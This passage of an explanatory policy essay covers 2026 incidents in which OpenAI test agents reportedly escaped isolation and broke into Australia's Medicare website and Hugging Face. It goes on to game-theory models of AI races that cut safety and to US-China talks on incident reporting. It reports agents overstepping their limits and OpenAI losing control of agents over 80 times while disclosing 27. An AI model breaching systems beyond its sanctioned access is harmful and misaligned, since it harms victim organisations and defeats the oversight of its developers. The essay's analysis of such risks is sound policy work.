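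OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents.

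On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans to require AI companies to report breaches and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, in a bill due in 2027. The review had asked the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review also asked for options for a new criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents.

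OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment in Australia for the June breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website people around the world use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was evaluating its models, one of them unreleased, and had meant to isolate them from the internet. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on California's later lawsuit against OpenAI, says that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets.

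The authorities learned of the breach at Hugging Face quickly because the company noticed it itself. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement agencies, which it did not name. It did not know whose agent was responsible until OpenAI came forward on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the companies had no general duty to report what had happened.

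American politicians responded within two months. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties demanded information from OpenAI. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic.

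California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without proper safeguards. It is asking the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

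### Where small incidents fall

Small pathogen releases usually harm people near the laboratory, as at Birmingham and Sverdlovsk, so the government that regulates the laboratory gets an early warning and a reason to act. A small AI incident may provide neither if the victims live abroad, because the developer's government may not hear about the incident and its voters have little reason to demand stricter rules.

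This could distort a regulator's view of the danger. Suppose a country's AI systems cause 100 break-ins a year, 20 of them within its borders, and the regulator hears only from domestic victims. It will think safeguards fail a fifth as often as they do. Companies' disclosures may not correct the error. SGGP reports that, according to the California lawsuit, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of these cases public.

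The two breaches seem to fit this concern. The Australian breach came first, and no government knew about it for 12 weeks. The American breach led to questions from senators and a lawsuit in the company's home state. California filed its case almost two months after Albanese's announcement, but the case centres on Hugging Face.

But the comparison is weak evidence that American authorities care less about Australians. The senators wrote to OpenAI two weeks before the Medicare breach became public, so they could not have been reacting to it. The attack on Hugging Face also involved hundreds of agents and customer data, while the Medicare agent obtained mostly harmless statistics, so an impartial regulator would have started with Hugging Face too. The Federal Trade Commission's demands do not settle whether Australians matter less to American authorities, because Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI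 and Anthropic following safety failures* describes them as covering safety incidents in general, along with marketing and privacy.

The American breach also helped to reveal the Australian one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Medicare incident while reviewing its records after the attack on Hugging Face. If there had been no American victim, the company might have taken much longer to look for victims abroad.

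Changes made after a domestic incident can also protect foreigners. Kwon told the Sydney hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. If a Californian court orders stricter testing, Australians will benefit even though California sued over an attack on an American company.

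If small incidents are common, a large host country will probably have a domestic victim soon. Suppose that 100 incidents strike organisations around the world at random, in proportion to population. The chance that none of them is American is less than 2%, and the real chance is lower because many internet companies are American. For a host country the size of the United Kingdom, with 0.9% of the world's people, the chance of no domestic victim is about 40%. The concern that foreigners suffer first is therefore more serious for small host countries than for the United States.

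It is also more serious when incidents are rare and severe. A single attack that shut down hospitals or a power grid in another country could do great harm before the developer's own government had a domestic case to learn from. The victims' government would have good reason to demand safer testing, but the company's laboratories would be outside its territory. Australia could question Kwon in Sydney because OpenAI chose to send him, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

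## Adding competition between countries to the AI calculation

The earlier calculations consider one government's decision in isolation and estimate how much harm its own people would avoid if it were stricter. This works for a laboratory, because stopping a dangerous experiment removes the danger of that experiment. But if a country stops building a very capable AI system, a rival might build a similar one a few months later, and a disaster would then kill the same people. A government can therefore know that its whole population is at stake and still see little reason to hold back alone.

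### Risks that add and risks that replace each other

Suppose two countries each have a laboratory with an independent 10% chance of causing a pandemic. The chance that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the combined risk is 19%. If one country closes its laboratory, the risk falls to 10%.

Now suppose the two countries are racing to build an AI system far more capable than people, and only the first such system matters. It either works safely and leaves the rival no chance to catch up, or escapes control and harms everyone. If each country's system would have a 10% chance of disaster, the total risk is 10%, because only one will be first. If the leading country stops, the rival builds the system and the risk is still 10%, so the leading country has lost the benefit of being first without making its people safer.

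The table varies the rival's carelessness. The country's own risk is 10% throughout, and it would win the AI race if it continued.

| Rival's risk | Two laboratories | After the country closes its own | AI, if the country continues | AI, if the country stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 28% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Closing the laboratory reduces the risk in every row, whereas stopping work on AI reduces it only if the rival is more careful, and doubles it if the rival is twice as careless.

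When the two rivals are equally careless, the share of harm that falls at home does not affect the case for stopping. Stopping prevents no harm at home or abroad, so a government that cared equally about everyone would have no more reason to stop than a selfish one.

Each side may easily believe that the other is more careless, but they cannot both be right. Shulman and Thornley also point out that the developer most likely to release a dangerous system is the one that most underestimates the danger. This is a reason to doubt a government's confidence that its own developers are safer.

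### When a rival copies restraint

Harm at home matters again if stopping might persuade the rival to stop too. Suppose a disaster would kill all 340 million Americans. At $10 million per life, the value Jones used, the loss would be $3,400 trillion. Suppose also that building the first system safely would be worth $100 trillion to the United States, that the rival's success would be worth nothing to the United States, and that each side's system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

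If the United States stops, it gives up a 90% chance of gaining $100 trillion, an expected gain of $90 trillion. If the rival is certain to copy it, stopping also avoids an expected loss of $340 trillion. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival copies it is above about 26%. With a 1% risk of disaster, stopping permanently would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to copy it, because the United States would give up $99 trillion to avoid an expected loss of $34 trillion. A temporary pause that both sides kept would cost less.

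The rival might also become more careful without stopping, because it would no longer be in a race. If its risk fell from 10% to 4%, the United States would avoid $204 trillion of expected losses by giving up $90 trillion. These figures are all invented, but they illustrate how heavily the case for restraint depends on the rival's reaction. With laboratories, a country can make its own people safer through regulation however its rival reacts.

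Some AI risks add up like laboratory risks. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare website, no rival's agent was about to do the same, so better monitoring at OpenAI would have prevented harm whatever other developers did. Even the risks from the first and second very capable systems may add up. If the first system does not cause a disaster and the loser of the race later builds its own, the world faces a second 10% risk, and the total is again 19%.

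### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of the idea that competition leads developers to cut safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

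A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team does not care which team succeeds safely, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The disaster harms every team, but each still has a reason to take risks. Suppose that there are two teams with full enmity, that µ is 1, and that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The race then goes as follows:

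1. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning, and no disaster can happen.
2. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its chance of winning safely is 0.9 × 59.5%, or about 54%, so it gains from the change.
3. The other team's chance of winning safely has fallen to 40.5%. It can raise this to 45% by lowering its own safety level to 0.9.
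4. Both teams are now worse off than at the start, but each still gains by cutting a little more.
5. They stop at a safety level of 0.5. Each now has a 25% chance of winning safely, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

The stopping point comes from comparing a small gain with a small loss. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which it would do with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

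s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if this is above 1. The chance that a rival causes the disaster does not appear in the cost, because the team cannot change how careful the rival is. Its own caution protects it only when it wins.

The next table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
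|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by being careless. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

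Less hostility between teams always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero, because a team has less to lose if a rival succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between countries, sharing technology and merging projects.

Information about capabilities can be dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut back on safety. The risk is lowest when nobody knows any team's capability. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other conditions. Knowing everyone's can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

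The model describes teams, but it applies to countries if each country acts as one team. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows µ or e for real developers. The most important assumption here is that, at full enmity, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. A government that expected a disaster to kill its entire population would presumably consider the disaster worse.

### Whether a worse disaster would restrain the race

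Recent papers allow the disaster to be much worse than defeat, and they disagree about whether this helps. The most pessimistic is Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which compares a country that releases a powerful AI first, the leader, with one that follows. The leader pays a cost I and receives the AI's value V if it is safe, which has probability π. If it is not safe, both countries suffer the loss D. When the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, the payoffs are:

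leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

For example, suppose the cost is $1 trillion, the loss from disaster is $100 trillion and the chance of safety is 90%. A country prefers to lead if the AI is worth more than about $1.1 trillion, but releasing the AI has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than about $12.2 trillion. If it is worth $5 trillion, the leader expects to lose $6.5 trillion and the follower $10 trillion, so each country would rather lead. If the disaster cost ten times as much, the AI would have to be worth about $112 trillion to justify its release, but the threshold for preferring to lead would still be about $1.1 trillion.

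Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that decides not to launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. Similarly, a country that decides not to do a dangerous pathogen experiment escapes the danger from that experiment.

The result becomes more extreme if a country thinks its rival is less careful. In the example, suppose it thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and the rival's has an 80% chance. Leading would then reduce its expected loss from disaster by $10 trillion, ten times the cost of leading. The country would release even a worthless AI to keep the rival from going first, and a greater fear of disaster would make it more eager to lead.

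Sharing the AI's value between countries could weaken this incentive. If the leader and follower each received half, neither would have a reason to pay the extra cost of going first. In the example, countries would stop racing to release AI that was not worth the risk only if the follower received at least about 48% of the value. Rival governments would find it hard to enforce a promise to share this much.

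Tan's argument assumes that one country will release the AI if the other does not. Both would still gain from an agreement to wait, because they would avoid the expected losses if neither released it. The argument applies to a race already under way that neither side expects to stop. Tan says that Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the earlier decision about whether to race at all in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

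### Conditions under which rivals would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster, while pausing makes its own AI system completely safe. C is how bad a disaster is relative to how good a safe win is, so if C is 2, a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if the loser gains as much as the winner. σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build such a system.

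The table gives the values of C at which two equally capable states change their behaviour, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Each pauses only if the other does | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

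In the middle range, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes the competition as a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better to race even if it were sure that the other would pause.

Unequal states can behave differently. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leading state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the weaker state races to catch up.

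In the dollar example above, a disaster cost 34 times as much as a safe win was worth, far above every threshold in the table. Tan found that the size of the disaster makes no difference, but it matters in this model because a state that "pauses" can still win. In the first row, it has an 18% chance of winning against an equally capable rival that races, and if it wins, there is no disaster. If pausing meant giving up all chance of winning, the cost of disaster would cancel here too, and racing would be the better response to a racing rival however large C was.

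A pause in this model is therefore closer to very careful development than to a halt, because a state that stopped all work would not keep an 18% chance of building the system first. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its writers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the formulas are public, and the pessimistic result also depends on the assumption that somebody will go ahead.

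In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop AI and can change their speed over time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no risk while the more capable system is at or below the level that safety research can handle. The further it moves above that level, the greater the risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow at 20% a year if they raced, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If both slowed to match it, their profits would grow at 10% a year, but they would avoid the risk of disaster. If the yearly rate of disaster were constant whenever the firms were ahead of safety research, both would earn more by slowing if that rate were above 10%.

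Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the danger is low enough. When the danger is high enough, only mutual restraint is stable. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint more likely but never rules out a race. These firms care only about their own profits, so restraint would be easier if they also cared about deaths. They suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

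Secrecy has a different effect here than in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before using them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks the understanding can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use information to decide how much risk to take but not to punish a team that cheats. Openness is therefore more likely to help if rivals can still react to what they learn.

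### Doubts about the race

Pathogen research can involve rivalry too, as Fukuyama feared, and Tan says synthetic biology may have the same problem. If a banned experiment moves to another country, one risk replaces another, as in the AI example. But two countries can both do the experiment, and a laboratory that finishes first does not make its rival's work safe. A country that closes a laboratory therefore usually removes some risk, unless its decision causes more dangerous work elsewhere.

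The benefits of AI also spread abroad, which reduces what a country loses by letting a rival go first. In the simple case with two equally careless developers, the leading country loses 90% of the value of a safe win by stopping if the loser gets nothing. If the loser gains 90% as much as the winner, the leading country loses only 9% by stopping. Its people would still be no safer, but even a small chance that the rival would copy the decision might then justify stopping.

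Others doubt that the competition is a race with a decisive prize. Roussel and colleagues, who include Leonard Dung, cite work by Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum that challenges this assumption. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the argument that a country must build powerful AI because someone worse will otherwise do it.

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligent AI might give its owner a decisive advantage, but argue that this makes racing to build it a bad idea. If the AI would bring overwhelming military power, a race would make war between great powers and loss of control of the AI more likely. It would also threaten democracy in the country that won. The winner might therefore gain much less than governments expect.

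These objections weaken the case for racing but do not remove the incentive, because a government that wrongly believes winning would give it a decisive advantage will still act on that belief.

### Two American policies in 2026

In July 2026 the US government ended federal funding for what it considered the most dangerous pathogen research, without waiting for other countries to do the same. It gave global leadership in biotechnology as one reason to support the life sciences, but said that some experiments should not happen at home or abroad "in any circumstance".

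It was more cautious about restraining AI. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

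We would expect this if the government thought that stopping pathogen research makes Americans safer whatever other countries do, while slowing AI only helps a rival. Trump's stated reason supports this explanation. But the two policies differ in at least two other ways, so comparing them can't by itself show that the explanation is correct.

One difference is that the government funds much of the pathogen research it restricted, whereas private companies fund most frontier AI. But the July policy does not ban privately funded pathogen research either, so the two policies are more alike on private work than they first appear.

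The two technologies also differ in the size of their benefits. AI companies earn large sums and promise much more, while the value of enhanced pathogen research is disputed and few businesses depend on it. A government with no foreign rival might still have restricted the pathogen research and left AI unrestricted. The contrast therefore fits the theory but is weak evidence that rivalry caused the difference in policy.

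In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies.

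A developer that wants to slow down only if its rivals do too has the trust problem that Roussel and colleagues describe. But a company can easily voice public support for a joint slowdown, and doing so does not prove that it would keep to one.

Other governments have gone further than the American accord. Illinois has an audit law, and since August 2026 the European Union has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models. These rules also cover foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. A government can therefore influence foreign AI developers through access to its market, which would not work on a foreign virology laboratory that sells nothing. The EU also has less of a lead to lose than the United States, so fear of falling behind should discourage it less from regulating, although it may still worry about losing investment.

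### The dialogue between the United States and China

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the United States and China, the two countries most often described as rivals, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" according to the American announcement and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on how fast either country may develop AI.

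On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, planned around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. One week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks had not yet taken place. Public statements had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

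Sharing tests could reduce risk without making either country give up a lead, so it is easier to agree on than a pause. It could also make restraint easier later by helping each side judge how careful the other is. An incident channel has a narrower use, since it helps a country respond after something has gone wrong.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the planned channel between the two countries would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close rival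 also leads the team in front to take more risk when every team's capability is known.

The channel would first need information from companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home and then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States had no such general requirement when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.
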